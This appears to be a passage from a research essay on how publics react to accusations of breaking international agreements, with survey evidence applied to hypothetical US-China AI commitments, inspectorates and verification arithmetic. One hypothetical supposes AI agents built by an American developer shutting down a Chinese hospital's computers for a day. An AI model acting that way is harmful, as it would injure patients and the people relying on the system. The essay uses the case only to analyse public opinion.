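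Deciding in advance what happens if companies fail might have a larger effect. In the other half of their survey, Kolcava and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment on policies for meeting a government target for an industry. The policies varied in who chose the measures, whether companies' progress reports were public, who checked them and whether binding regulation would follow if companies missed the target.

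People disliked policies that left companies to regulate themselves. Policies designed by companies alone won 32% of their comparisons, compared with 43% for those designed by parliament alone and 65% for those designed by companies, campaign groups and parliament together. Policies with no monitoring won 37%, compared with 52% when the federal administration checked the reports and 60% when campaign groups also checked them. Making the reports public rather than confidential added 13 points. A threat of binding regulation by 2025, about five years away at the time, added 18 points over no threat, but a threat set for 2045 added only 5.

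These percentages only rank the designs, but the accord has several of the features that the Swiss respondents liked least. The companies set the standards, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and no law takes effect if a company misses its deadline. The text says only that it might "make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Congress would therefore have to decide the consequences after a breach, while the accused company lobbied against new rules.

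## Who announces the breach, and when criticism backfires

When a government or developer breaks an AI agreement, most people will hear about it from an interested party, such as a rival government, an ally, an international body or a critic at home. In the American climate experiments, foreign criticism of a half-kept promise made people think worse of their own government. Experiments in other countries have often found that people ignore such criticism, and some have found a backlash, in which people move away from the behaviour the critics want. None of these experiments was about AI.

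### Criticism as an attack on the nation

The best-known explanation of backlash comes from the political scientist Rochelle Terman. According to Lee (2023), in *Q&A*, Terman once worked for a human rights organisation focused on women in Muslim-majority countries, where she found that shaming, or publicly criticising a state for breaking a commitment, was often counterproductive.

In Terman's account, as Efrat and Yair (2022) summarise it in *International rankings and public opinion*, people are attached to their country, care about its international status and take some of their self-esteem from it. Foreign condemnation feels like an attempt to lower that status, so they become angry and defensive. Some come to support the criticised practice more than before, as a way of defending the country's honour. Tingley and Tomz, drawing on Terman's work, add that politicians can strengthen this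 reaction by describing the criticism as an attack on national sovereignty.

Terman and others expect backlash mainly when the critic seems hostile or condemns a deeply held custom. Failing to report an AI accident is not such a custom, so criticizing it should provoke less anger than criticizing, say, how a country treats women. But if the critic is the Chinese government, many Americans will see it as hostile whatever the subject.

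Criticism could also backfire without angering anyone. Tingley and Tomz note that accusing countries of violations may suggest that violations are common. If Americans heard every few months that another government had hidden an AI incident, some might conclude that hiding incidents is normal.

Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2024), in *Whose critique matters?*, tested the effect of the critic's identity. They showed Jewish Israelis criticism of their country's human rights record from an Israeli, a Jewish American or another American, speaking to either an Israeli or an international audience. Respondents liked the Israeli critic more and agreed with them more. They became less supportive of improving human rights practices only when the critic was not Israeli. Respondents thought Jewish Americans had better intentions than other Americans, but criticism from Jewish Americans still caused a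 backlash. Israeli critics seemed less constructive when they addressed an international audience, but the audience did not affect the other results.

### Bad grades

Ranking countries may seem a gentler form of criticism than denouncing them. Every year the US State Department grades countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 countries fully meet its minimum standards, Tier 2 countries fall short but are making significant efforts to meet them, and Tier 3 countries fall short and are not making significant efforts. In 2021 the department moved Israel from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

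That autumn, Efrat and Yair told 1,135 Israelis that the State Department had criticised their country for doing too little about trafficking. One group read nothing about grades. Other groups read either that the department had demoted Israel to Tier 2, which was true, or that it had demoted Israel to Tier 3, which was false. Everyone then said whether Israel should invest more in fighting trafficking even if that meant investing less in fighting other crimes. The share who agreed was 46% in the group that read nothing about grades, 45% among those who read about Tier 2 and 37% among those who read about Tier 3.

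The 9-point fall after the Tier 3 demotion is borderline evidence of a backlash, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of less than one. When Efrat and Yair used the full range of answers and adjusted for respondents' age, religiosity and politics, the fall was statistically significant but small, from 0.61 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the groups had read that the United States was criticising Israel, so the study measured the effect of adding a bad grade to criticism and can't show the effect of the criticism itself.

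Some respondents also read that India, Nigeria and Kazakhstan were in the same tier. Among those who thought Israel was in Tier 3, this brought support back up to about 45%, though the increase could be due to chance. Perhaps people mind a bad rating less when other countries share it.

Officials may react differently from voters. When the State Department put Israel in Tier 3 of its first human trafficking report in 2001, Israeli officials were alarmed and considerably stepped up their efforts against trafficking. An AI ranking could similarly push a government to act while annoying its voters.

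Cavari, Efrat and Yair (2024), in *Do international rankings affect public opinion?*, ran a larger study with 4,016 Israelis in August 2022. Respondents read that Israel ranked either 14th or 78th out of 180 countries, on either human rights or the environment. The rankings were fictitious and were attributed to the US government, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy democracies) or an invented non-governmental organisation.

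Israeli respondents accepted good news about their country's record but dismissed bad news. Cavari and colleagues compared respondents' ratings of that record, on a scale from 0 to 1, with how satisfied they had said they were before reading anything. Reading that Israel ranked 14th raised the ratings by 0.11 on human rights and 0.09 on the environment. Reading that it ranked 78th left the environmental rating almost unchanged and raised the human rights rating by 0.06, which the researchers interpret as a possible backlash. The publisher of the ranking made no difference, although Israelis trust the United States much more than most international organisations.

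The study had no control group without a ranking, and it worded the questions before and after the ranking differently, which could explain part of the 0.06 rise. A rank of 78th out of 180 is also in the better half, so some respondents may not have seen it as bad news.

### People who would rather not read it

These experiments made everyone read the criticism, but many people would skip it in real life. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*), Gruffydd-Jones (2026) tested whether this makes a difference. In June 2021, 1,163 Chinese internet users chose which of three articles they would like to read. The headlines were about the United States condemning China's response to COVID-19, foreign students in Guangzhou getting vaccinated, and monster movies losing their appeal. Whatever they chose, a random half then read the article about the American condemnation and the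 rest read the one about movies.

About a third of participants had chosen the condemnation, and they were less nationalist than the others. Reading it had almost no effect on them. Among the rest, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by about 5. It also made them about 5 points more likely to believe that China is democratic, but hardly changed their opinion of how the government had handled COVID-19.

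Gruffydd-Jones concludes that foreign criticism is most likely to cause a backlash when it is prominent enough to reach people who would normally avoid it. A government that wants a backlash can therefore publicise the criticism. The Chinese state-owned tabloid *Global Times* has published more than a hundred stories about American criticism of China's human rights record over twenty years. Critics who fear a backlash may do better to avoid publicity in the country they are criticising.

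The people most inclined to rally round their government would probably hear about an accusation that AI agents had closed a hospital, but probably not about a complaint over a missed meeting.

More encouragingly, people who had not wanted to read the condemnation became 5 to 6 points more supportive of independent inquiries into how their own authorities had first handled the outbreak. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that they may have wanted to prove their government had acted properly, or that the article made them more worried about the virus. If people offended by an accusation about AI reacted the same way, they might still welcome inspectors.

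### Persuading other countries

An accusing government also wants support from countries that aren't involved. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa in October 2024. All of them read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. One group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and another read that the International Criminal Court had accused them.

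The American accusation backfired, making people who read it less likely than the comparison group to believe that Russian leaders had committed war crimes and less supportive of measures such as sanctions. The court's accusation had almost no effect on average beliefs about guilt. It tended to raise support for sanctions and for aid to Ukraine, but the increases were often not statistically significant.

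Chaudoin and Lim explain the difference with Bayes' rule, a formula for how evidence should change a belief. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability *π* that the accused is guilty, and a probability *σ* that what the accuser says is accurate. After the accusation, her belief in guilt should be

*πσ* / (*πσ* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *σ*)).

If a person is 60% sure that a country broke the agreement and thinks its accuser is right 80% of the time, the accusation raises her belief to 86%. If she thinks the accuser is right half the time, her belief stays at 60%. If she thinks the accuser is right only 30% of the time, it falls to 39%, because an accusation from someone who is usually wrong is evidence of innocence. In this model, distrust of the accuser can cause backlash even without wounded pride.

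The subgroup results mostly fit the model. The American accusation lowered belief in Russian guilt by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale among people who had thought Russia was probably guilty but distrusted the United States. The court's accusation raised belief by 2.8 points among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, though that estimate is borderline. In all four countries people trusted the court more than the United States, by about 5 points in India and 18 in Turkey.

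These shifts are much smaller than those in the worked example, so the model predicts the direction of a reaction better than its size. By October 2024 most respondents had probably heard similar accusations for two years, so a newly reported AI breach might shift opinion more.

Accusations also changed trust in the accuser, raising it by about 1.8 points for the court and lowering it by about 1.5 points for the United States. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people may assume a court has weighed the evidence before speaking. If a government accuses others too often, each accusation could make the next one less believable.

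Chaudoin and Lim also cite two studies relevant to AI. One found that accusations from the country that suffered the violation had weak effects because people found them less credible. The other found that Chinese diplomats' attacks on the United States backfired in India.

### Praise instead of criticism

Egel's *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* tested whether praise or shaming from other countries would persuade people that their own country should join a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise increased support for joining, and shaming did not.

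Egel studied the decision to join, so the result is weak evidence about a country that joined and then cheated. It may be more useful for partial compliance. If Washington reported some AI incidents and left out others, Beijing could welcome the reports before asking about the gaps. That might avoid the problem in the climate experiments, where criticism reduced a government's reward for taking a small first step. But praise can make people complacent. In the study by Cavari and colleagues, Israelis who read that their country ranked 14th on the environment were slightly less keen on further government action than those who read that it ranked 78th.

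### What the accuser gains

Governments may publicly accuse other countries partly because their own voters like it, even if the accusations often fail to persuade their targets. Bassan-Nygate's *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* reports two experiments run in the United States in 2022, with 1,200 and 3,000 people. Respondents read about an unnamed country that violated human rights and learned whether the US government had publicly condemned it at the United Nations. In every version, the country continued the violations.

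In the first experiment, average approval of how the US government handled the situation was 3.0 on a seven-point scale without the condemnation and 5.3 with it. In the second, the gain was about 1.4 points, and at least as large when the other country was an American ally. People also saw a government that condemned others as more moral and more powerful. Some of the gain probably reflects relief that the government did not stay silent, since the comparison was with a government that did not condemn the country.

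Condemning others may also make people more tolerant of similar conduct at home. In the first experiment, opposition to the use of torture in the United States was 0.2 points lower among people who read about the condemnation, but the evidence from the second was weaker.

A president who accused Beijing of hiding an AI incident might therefore become more popular even if the accusation changed nothing in China. This is a particular problem for the incident channel, because using it quietly would not win a president public approval. Accusers will usually have something to gain, so voters and foreign governments have good reason to ask what it is.

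### Why shaming worked on climate

The subject of the criticism explains part of the difference between these results and those of Tingley and Tomz. Israelis dismissed a poor environmental ranking but may have reacted defiantly to a poor human rights ranking. Human rights divide Israelis much more than the environment does, and people have more reason to resist being told that their country abuses others. However, Cavari and colleagues cite research on both climate and human rights as evidence that shaming can increase pressure on governments to comply.

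Nationality does not fully explain when criticism backfires. Israelis are used to foreign criticism and many Chinese people see the United States as a rival, whereas Americans rarely hear that the world condemns them. These differences may affect how each public responds. But Efrat and Yair cite a study in which Americans became less supportive of ending prolonged solitary confinement after learning that non-governmental organisations had criticised it, and note that dislike of the critics did not seem to be the reason. In the American climate results, foreign criticism turned both Democrats and Republicans against the government, though it had a smaller effect on Republicans.

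The studies also asked different questions. Tingley and Tomz asked whether people approved of their government's actions. Efrat and Yair asked whether the government should spend more on one problem at the expense of others. Gruffydd-Jones found that people could come to like their government more without changing their minds about the criticized policy. A person could therefore disapprove of the US government for hiding an AI incident but not support the stricter reporting that foreign critics demanded.

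The most important difference for AI is probably what people knew for certain. In the climate experiments, respondents read as fact that the government had missed its target, and the critics only added that this was shameful. The Israelis had little evidence besides the grade, so anyone who resented it could decide that the Americans were wrong. A missed deadline for an AI dialogue resembles the climate case, because anyone can check the date. The public's reaction to a hidden incident will be more like the Israeli case and depend much more on whether people trust the accuser.

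### One breach, three announcements

Suppose AI agents built by an American developer shut down a Chinese hospital's computers for a day, and the White House knew but never used the incident channel. Suppose also that the agreement had an inspectorate staffed by neutral countries, which the real one lacks. Nobody has tested how Americans would react, so what follows is inference.

The table applies Chaudoin and Lim's model to an American who, after hearing rumours, thinks there is a 40% chance that the story is true. The figures for her trust in each announcer are invented.

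| Who announces the breach | How often she thinks the announcer is right | Her belief in the story afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 30% | 22% |
| Inspectorate | 70% | 61% |
| Washington | 95% | 93% |

If Beijing announced the breach, many Americans would probably not believe it, and some might rally behind the president. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from how Chinese readers reacted to American criticism and how Indian readers reacted to Chinese attacks on the United States. Democrats might react differently, because they view China more warmly than Republicans do and have little reason to protect Trump. The effect on support for the agreement is even less certain. Some Americans might want to leave a channel that Beijing seemed to be using for propaganda, while others might want an investigation to prove Beijing wrong.

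If Washington admitted the breach itself, Americans would have no foreign accuser to resent. Most people would believe the news, and approval of the government would probably fall, though an apology might limit the damage, as it did in the climate experiments. But a government has little reason to volunteer such news, so a state attorney general or a member of Congress is more likely to reveal it. The Israeli evidence suggests a domestic critic would cause less backlash than a foreign one. In the United States, though, that critic would usually belong to a party, and the president's supporters might treat a Democratic senator much like a foreign critic.

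The inspectorate would probably be more believable than Beijing, but Americans might not trust it. Chaudoin and Lim's respondents trusted the International Criminal Court, whereas the US government imposed sanctions on it in 2025. Trump could also dismiss the inspectors as "globalist".

An inspectorate might also be reluctant to accuse anyone. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports a survey of more than 800 climate negotiators and experts, 77% of whom supported publicly comparing countries' efforts. They most wanted scientists and neutral international bodies to do the criticising. But Emily Carlton, one of the researchers, said that these international bodies exist to get countries to cooperate and don't publicly condemn them, and that campaign groups and the media are more effective critics. So the inspectors might publish a cautious finding,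 and most Americans would then hear about it from a politician or a newspaper.

How a finding is presented could also matter. Efrat and Yair suggest comparing a country with its own past performance instead of grading it below its peers. For example, an inspectorate could report that Washington had disclosed four of six known incidents this year, compared with five of six last year. That would be harder to take as an insult than a bottom-category rating, and easier to check.

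If a Chinese laboratory had shut down an American hospital instead, Washington would be the injured party making the accusation. Chaudoin and Lim's results suggest that people in countries such as Turkey and Indonesia would be more likely to believe the inspectors than Washington, so Washington would do better abroad by letting the inspectors announce the breach first. But the president would probably gain more approval at home by making the accusation himself.

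## When the accused disputes the evidence

News of a breach usually reaches people as an accusation, then a reply, and sometimes a statement from experts who aren't sure.

The United States and China had this kind of dispute over nuclear testing in 2026. On 6 February, US undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to restart its own tests, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization said the same day that its worldwide monitoring network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026).

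Eleven days later, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had detected a tiny tremor. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the signal was consistent with an explosion but too weak to show whether it was one. The CTBTO reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes of TNT, and said it could not confidently determine their cause from that data alone. In late September, American officials were still pressing China in private talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

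After seven months, people following the story still had only one government's accusation, another's denial and an inconclusive measurement. Both countries have signed the test-ban treaty but not ratified it, and it is not in force, so compliance is voluntary, as it is with their AI commitments. Unlike those commitments, the test ban has a monitoring network.

### Three ways to answer an accusation

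Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, sorted the replies of accused governments into three kinds and tested how well each one works.

- **Denial:** the government disputes the facts. Iran at first blamed a mechanical fault for the loss of a civilian airliner that its own military had shot down in January 2020. A denial can also be partial, as when the Bush administration put the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib down to "a few bad apples".
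- **Attack on the rule:** the government admits what it did but argues that the law, or the body enforcing it, is not legitimate. The United States did this in the 1980s, when it belittled the International Court of Justice, which had ruled against its support for rebels in Nicaragua.
- **Claim of special circumstances:** the government accepts the rule in general but argues that it should not apply this time. Russia described its invasion of Ukraine as self-defence.

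Morse and Pratt expected that how much people want to punish a government depends on how certain they are that it did what its accusers say and how outraged they are by the conduct. A denial should make people less certain, and the other two replies should make them less outraged.

A September 2024 survey of about 2,800 Americans used quotas to match the census. Each person read two scenarios set five years in the future. In one, news outlets reported that an unnamed country's troops may have invaded its neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, a government was accused of locking up members of opposition groups, with dozens of deaths. Some people read that the accused government declined to comment, and others read one of three replies. In the invasion scenario, the government blamed separatists, called the rules on military force obsolete, or said it was defending itself against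 countries that harbour terrorists. Some of those who read a reply also read that a United Nations expert body had rebutted it.

Respondents then rated their support for four punishments, including a public demand to stop and economic sanctions. Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into one index. The table shows the effect of each reply compared with declining to comment.

| Reply | Certainty | Outrage | Wish to punish | Effect of a UN rebuttal on the wish to punish |
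|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Fell by 0.3 on a five-point scale | No clear change | Fell by 0.16 | Cancelled the fall |
| Attack on the rule | Rose | No clear change | No clear change | No clear effect |
| Special circumstances | No clear change | Fell | Fell by 0.28 | Recovered 0.10 of the fall |

The fall of 0.16 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest. The fall of 0.28, caused by a one-sentence excuse, is about 50% larger than the effect of telling people whether the accused country had a history of keeping or breaking international law.

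The UN's rebuttals worked much better against denials than against excuses. When a government claimed special circumstances and the UN contradicted it, demand for punishment was still about 0.18 lower than when a government declined to comment. An unchallenged denial lowered demand by about the same amount. Morse and Pratt suggest that Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on right and wrong, or that people may generally change their minds more easily about facts. Reminding people that critics had accused the UN of bias made little difference, though the experiment was too small to detect modest effects.

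### Officials react much like voters

Voters rarely decide on sanctions, so Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with officials in November and December 2024. They messaged about 22,000 LinkedIn users who worked in the foreign and defence ministries of nine countries, including the United States, India and Nigeria. About 2% took part, and the final sample was 285 people, 56% of them American.

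The officials' reactions were similar to the public's. Excuses based on special circumstances clearly reduced their wish to punish, denials probably did (*p* = 0.07), and attacks on the rule did not. The UN could again cancel the effect of denials but not of excuses. Officials from richer countries such as Britain and Canada seemed to respond to excuses but not denials, while those from countries such as Pakistan and South Africa seemed to do the reverse. These differences could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. If they are real, a government accused of breaking an AI agreement might do best to offer excuses to richer countries and denials to countries such as Pakistan and South Africa.

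### What carries over to AI

A government accused of hiding an AI incident could say that no incident happened, that the agreement was a bad one, or that it kept quiet to protect an investigation or a military secret. The last reply fits AI incidents well because many of them involve security. If Americans judged these replies as they judged the excuses for invasion and repression, the last would be the most effective, and even neutral inspectors could only partly rebut it.

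The result for attacks on the rule is the least likely to apply to AI agreements. Morse and Pratt chose long-standing prohibitions that most people accept, and they expect open attacks on a rule to be easier when people are weakly committed to it. Few voters can be strongly committed to an AI pledge that is a few months old, so a president who dismissed it as a bad deal might persuade many voters.

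The UN body in the invasion scenario also had conclusive evidence. It said that physical evidence and eyewitness testimony confirmed the invasion. The test-ban monitors could not make a similar claim about China, and AI inspectors might be in the same position. In that case, a denial would probably keep much of its effect, though Morse and Pratt did not test a rebuttal from an organisation that was unsure.

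These results also cover only the wish to punish, and a reply from the accused country could affect support for an agreement differently. Americans who believed Beijing's excuse might be less willing to impose sanctions but also see less reason to leave the agreement. The respondents also judged an unnamed country in a dispute that did not involve their own. Americans would probably be more sceptical of a denial from Beijing after an attack on an American hospital, so the results may be a better guide to opinion in countries that were not involved.

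### Whether the public sees a breach at all

Governments also answer to their own citizens. In an earlier paper, *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) proposed that leaders choose the reply that appeals to their own political coalition, which might be an apology or open defiance. If an agreement is loosely worded, a leader can also argue that there was nothing to apologise for.

Audience costs can restrain a leader only if voters recognise a violation. Reiter and Greenhill (2024), in *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance*, tested this argument on military alliances. In two experiments, American adults considered whether to send troops to an ally in trouble. Support for sending troops fell significantly when the president and the Senate opposition leader both argued that the treaty created no legal duty to intervene, but the president's argument had no effect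 when the opposition leader disagreed. The legal argument also persuaded more people than an argument about the national interest.

Information about a treaty usually increases public support for honoring it. University of Georgia's *Defense treaties affect support of military action* describes a survey of more than 1,500 people who read about a possible crisis between North and South Korea. Those who were also told about the US alliance with South Korea were more supportive of military action to protect it, and the effect was largest among political independents. Reiter and Greenhill agree that alliance commitments still matter to the public, but their results suggest that leaders can weaken this effect by arguing that the treaty does not cover the case.

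An American president who had not told Beijing about an AI accident would therefore do better to argue that the agreement did not cover that kind of accident than that reporting it was not in America's interest. But the argument would probably fail if the opposition leader contradicted him, and opposition leaders usually have much to gain from doing so. The two parties would be more likely to agree if both wanted to keep something from Beijing, such as a weakness in American cyber defences. Voters may also need less persuading that a notification was optional, because making a phone call is a much less serious step than sending troops into a war, but nobody has tested this.

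### Terms an AI agreement would have to define

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR that the test ban treaty does not define an explosion. He said China and Russia may interpret the treaty as allowing small nuclear chain reactions, while the United States limits itself to tests that start no chain reaction. If Lewis is right, China could have run a small test in 2020 and still believe that it had complied.

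An agreement on advanced AI would need to define harder terms. One common proposal is a training limit, which caps the computation a developer may use to train a model. Suppose the limit is 100 septillion (10²⁶) operations, and a developer uses 90 septillion in the main training run and another 30 septillion refining the model afterwards. The developer is 10% below the limit if the agreement counts only the main run, but 20% above it if the agreement counts everything. An accuser could cite one figure and the accused government the other, and both would be correct.

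A capability threshold would restrict a model according to what it can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction and, if the results indicate an unmanageable risk, to reduce that risk before releasing the model widely. Someone would have to decide which tests to use and which scores count as unmanageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of such tests as still at an early stage, so two competent laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same model.

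A precise number would make a breach easier to recognise, but Baker and colleagues point out that a rule can be easy to check without achieving its purpose. A developer could stay under a training limit and still build something dangerous, and the public might then be angry at a government that had broken no rule. Morse and Pratt make the same point about international law in general, that a government can lose support over conduct lawyers would defend or face no consequences for a clear violation.

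### What verification could show

Verification can reduce these disputes but not end them, because it gives the parties what Scher and Thiergart call "greater confidence" in one another rather than proof.

Baker and colleagues studied how states could check rules on large-scale AI work, by which they mean work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Each state would declare what it was using its large computing clusters for. Inspectors would then check that the declarations were true, that the declared work followed the rules, and that the state had no large undeclared clusters or uses. The evidence could come from six largely independent sources:

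- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in one another's compliance, but that the chip-based methods need much more research first. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, though it is less clear how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart similarly judge that most methods need years of development, but that inspectors who could visit data centres and count chips could replace some of the missing technology. They think it would be difficult to verify that a country was not conducting a large training run.

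The results would be probabilities, such as the example Baker and colleagues give of a country being 90% likely to be compliant. Methods based on samples and estimates may also fail to distinguish a small violation from random noise, much as the test-ban network cannot identify very small explosions. These methods would do little to reveal breaches of the incident channel, because a government can stay silent about an accident without using extra computing power. Evidence of such a breach would have to come mainly from whistleblowers, intelligence agencies or the victims.

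To protect commercial and military secrets, compliance tests might give inspectors only a yes or no answer. An inspectorate could then announce a breach but have little evidence to show the public, whereas the UN experts in Morse and Pratt's study could cite physical evidence and witnesses.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose an AI agreement has an inspectorate whose checks raise an alarm in 80% of real breaches and in 5% of cases where the country has done nothing wrong (these figures are invented). The probability that an alarm is right depends on how common breaches are, so a 5% false alarm rate does not mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right.

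If 10% of countries are breaking the rules, 100 out of every 1,000 checks involve a real breach. Eighty of those set off an alarm. Of the 900 checks on compliant countries, 5% also set one off, which adds 45 false alarms. There are 125 alarms in total, and 80 of them are correct, or 64%. If only 1% of countries are breaking the rules, there are 8 correct alarms for every 49.5 false ones, so an alarm is right only 14% of the time. This is Bayes' rule again, but with two accuracy figures instead of one: *d*, the share of breaches that the checks detect, and *f*, the share of compliant cases that set off a false alarm. If *b* is the chance of a breach before the alarm, the chance that the alarm is correct is

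*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, such as staff interviews after a sensor reading. The figures in the table are for a second check as accurate as the first.

| Chance of a breach before any check | After one alarm | After a second alarm | If the second check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 27% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 3% |

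An inspectorate that announced every first alarm would therefore often accuse innocent countries. If it carried out 160 checks a year on countries that all kept the rules, it would raise about eight false alarms. Each accused country would truthfully deny the breach, but the public could not tell its denial from a false one, and the inspectorate could not rebut the denial because it would not know whether it was true. Chaudoin and Lim's results on war crimes suggest that some accusers lose trust by making accusations, and an inspectorate that was often wrong would presumably lose more.

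Inspectors could investigate quietly before announcing anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could first ask the country for clarification, then check the suspicious site more closely, and only later use more intrusive methods. They cite earlier arms control work that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal with ambiguous findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, commonly responds to some unclear findings by recounting a facility's nuclear material, although this is slow and expensive.

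Waiting is also risky, because a few weeks could matter if the suspected breach is a dangerous training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases inspectors could demand that a country switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation, but journalists would probably notice if large data centres stopped working. A government that learned of the alarm might also leak it, especially if accusing a rival would be popular at home. If the alarm has to become public before it is confirmed, the inspectorate could describe it as unconfirmed and say how often such alarms turn out to be wrong. The test-ban monitors did something similar when they published the limit of what their network could detect.

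Even a carefully worded announcement would not persuade everyone equally, because people start with different expectations. Suppose an American thinks there is a 60% chance that China is cheating. After one alarm from this imaginary inspectorate, she should be 96% sure. A Chinese reader who had put the chance at 1% should be only 14% sure. Both would have interpreted the alarm correctly, but she might want to punish Beijing while he still thought the inspectors had probably made a mistake.

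## What happened to support when real treaties were broken

In most experiments, people read a few sentences about a breach once and react minutes later. Real breaches stay in the news for months while leaders argue about who is to blame. Pollsters followed American opinion through such disputes over three agreements, none of them about AI: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Russia, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement.

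The disputes involved both breaches and withdrawals. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and Iran eventually exceeded the nuclear deal's limits on enriched uranium. The INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement allowed members to withdraw, so the United States broke no obligation by leaving them. It left the Iran deal, which had no withdrawal rules, while inspectors were still certifying that Iran was complying.

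### Russia and the missile treaty

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned land-based missiles with ranges between 310 and 3,420 miles. The Obama administration accused Russia of violating it in July 2014. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. Trump repeated the American accusation in October 2018 and formally began a six-month withdrawal on 2 February 2019.

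A University of Maryland survey of registered voters had finished the day before (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019, *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*). Respondents read about the accusations and denials on both sides, then an argument for leaving and an argument for staying. The argument for leaving, which cited Russian violations and China's missiles, convinced 65%, and the argument for staying convinced 68%. When asked to choose, 66% wanted to stay and work with Russia on both sides' concerns, while 30% wanted to start withdrawing. So at least 31% found the argument for leaving convincing but still chose to stay.

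Despite doubts about Russia, these voters also supported New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Eighty-two percent wanted to extend it, including 77% of Republicans. Only 44% found it convincing to argue that Russia should not be rewarded with an extension after violating the INF Treaty.

Pollsters do not appear to have asked a matching question before 2014, so nobody can say how much the accusation of Russian cheating reduced support for the INF Treaty. The option of staying in the treaty also included a promise of new talks, which made it more attractive than just tolerating the cheating.

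### Iran and the nuclear deal

Of the three, the Iran deal most resembles the AI commitments that Trump and Xi made. It was a political commitment between rivals, and the Senate never ratified it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Unlike the AI commitments, the deal let inspectors check compliance.

CNN (2018) reported a poll of 1,015 adults taken just before Trump announced the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Sixty-two percent believed that Iran had violated the deal, although UN inspectors had found that it was complying. Yet 63% said the United States should not withdraw, and 29% said it should. At least 25% must have held both views, so at least four in ten of those who thought Iran had violated the deal still wanted to stay in it. In October 2017, 67% had opposed withdrawing, according to Financial Tribune's *67%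 of Americans Want to Stay in Iran Deal*. The 4-point fall could be due to chance.

Americans had expected little from the Iran deal. In 2015, 63% of voters thought it was unlikely to stop Iran from building a nuclear programme, and in June 2026, 64% thought a new agreement was unlikely to stop Iran from pursuing nuclear weapons, according to Fox News. These figures fit the idea that news of cheating has less effect on people who already expect it.

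Not all of the 63% who wanted to stay firmly supported the deal. CNN told respondents that the deal was meant to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. HuffPost noted that in a Pew survey from the same period, disapproval of the deal exceeded approval by 8 points. According to The Wire, when Reuters and Ipsos pollsters recorded "don't know" answers, 42% wanted to remain, 29% wanted to leave and 28% did not know. Soon after the exit, pollsters asked people to choose between leaving and trying to renegotiate. The Hill's *Majority believes U.S. is losing influence in Middle East* reports that 46% agreed with leaving and 54% preferred to renegotiate. As with the proposed ban on powerful AI, the alternative offered changed the result.

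Iran began exceeding the limits after the United States left, and this hardly changed American support either. In September 2023, 63% wanted the United States to take part in an agreement that exchanged sanctions relief for strict nuclear limits. In April 2025, 61% of 1,019 adults surveyed did, according to *Six in 10 Americans Support US Participation in a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (El Baz and Smeltz, 2025). The question did not mention Iran's breaches, so some supporters may have imagined a new deal that Iran would keep.

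Iranians reacted very differently when the United States left the nuclear deal. In April 2018, before the exit, 67% said that if the United States withdrew, Iran should retaliate rather than keep to the deal, according to The Iran Primer's *Poll*. In a later survey, also reported by The Iran Primer, approval of the deal fell below half for the first time. About three in five wanted Iran to withdraw, and three in four supported gradually exceeding the deal's limits until other countries delivered the promised economic benefits.

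This is the clearest sign of conditional support in any of the three cases, but unfairness may not be the whole explanation. Iranians lost much of what the deal was supposed to give them, and their government was already exceeding the limits when they were asked about it in the later survey. Americans would probably react more mildly if Beijing stopped using an AI incident channel, because they would lose warnings rather than income, and many would never notice.

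### Two series of polls

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has asked Americans the same questions about the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement since 2016. The table shows the share who said the United States should participate. The 2023 figures are from Friedhoff's *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements*, and the rest are from *America Engaged* (Smeltz, Daalder and colleagues, 2018).

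| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 71% | 62% | 68% | 68% |
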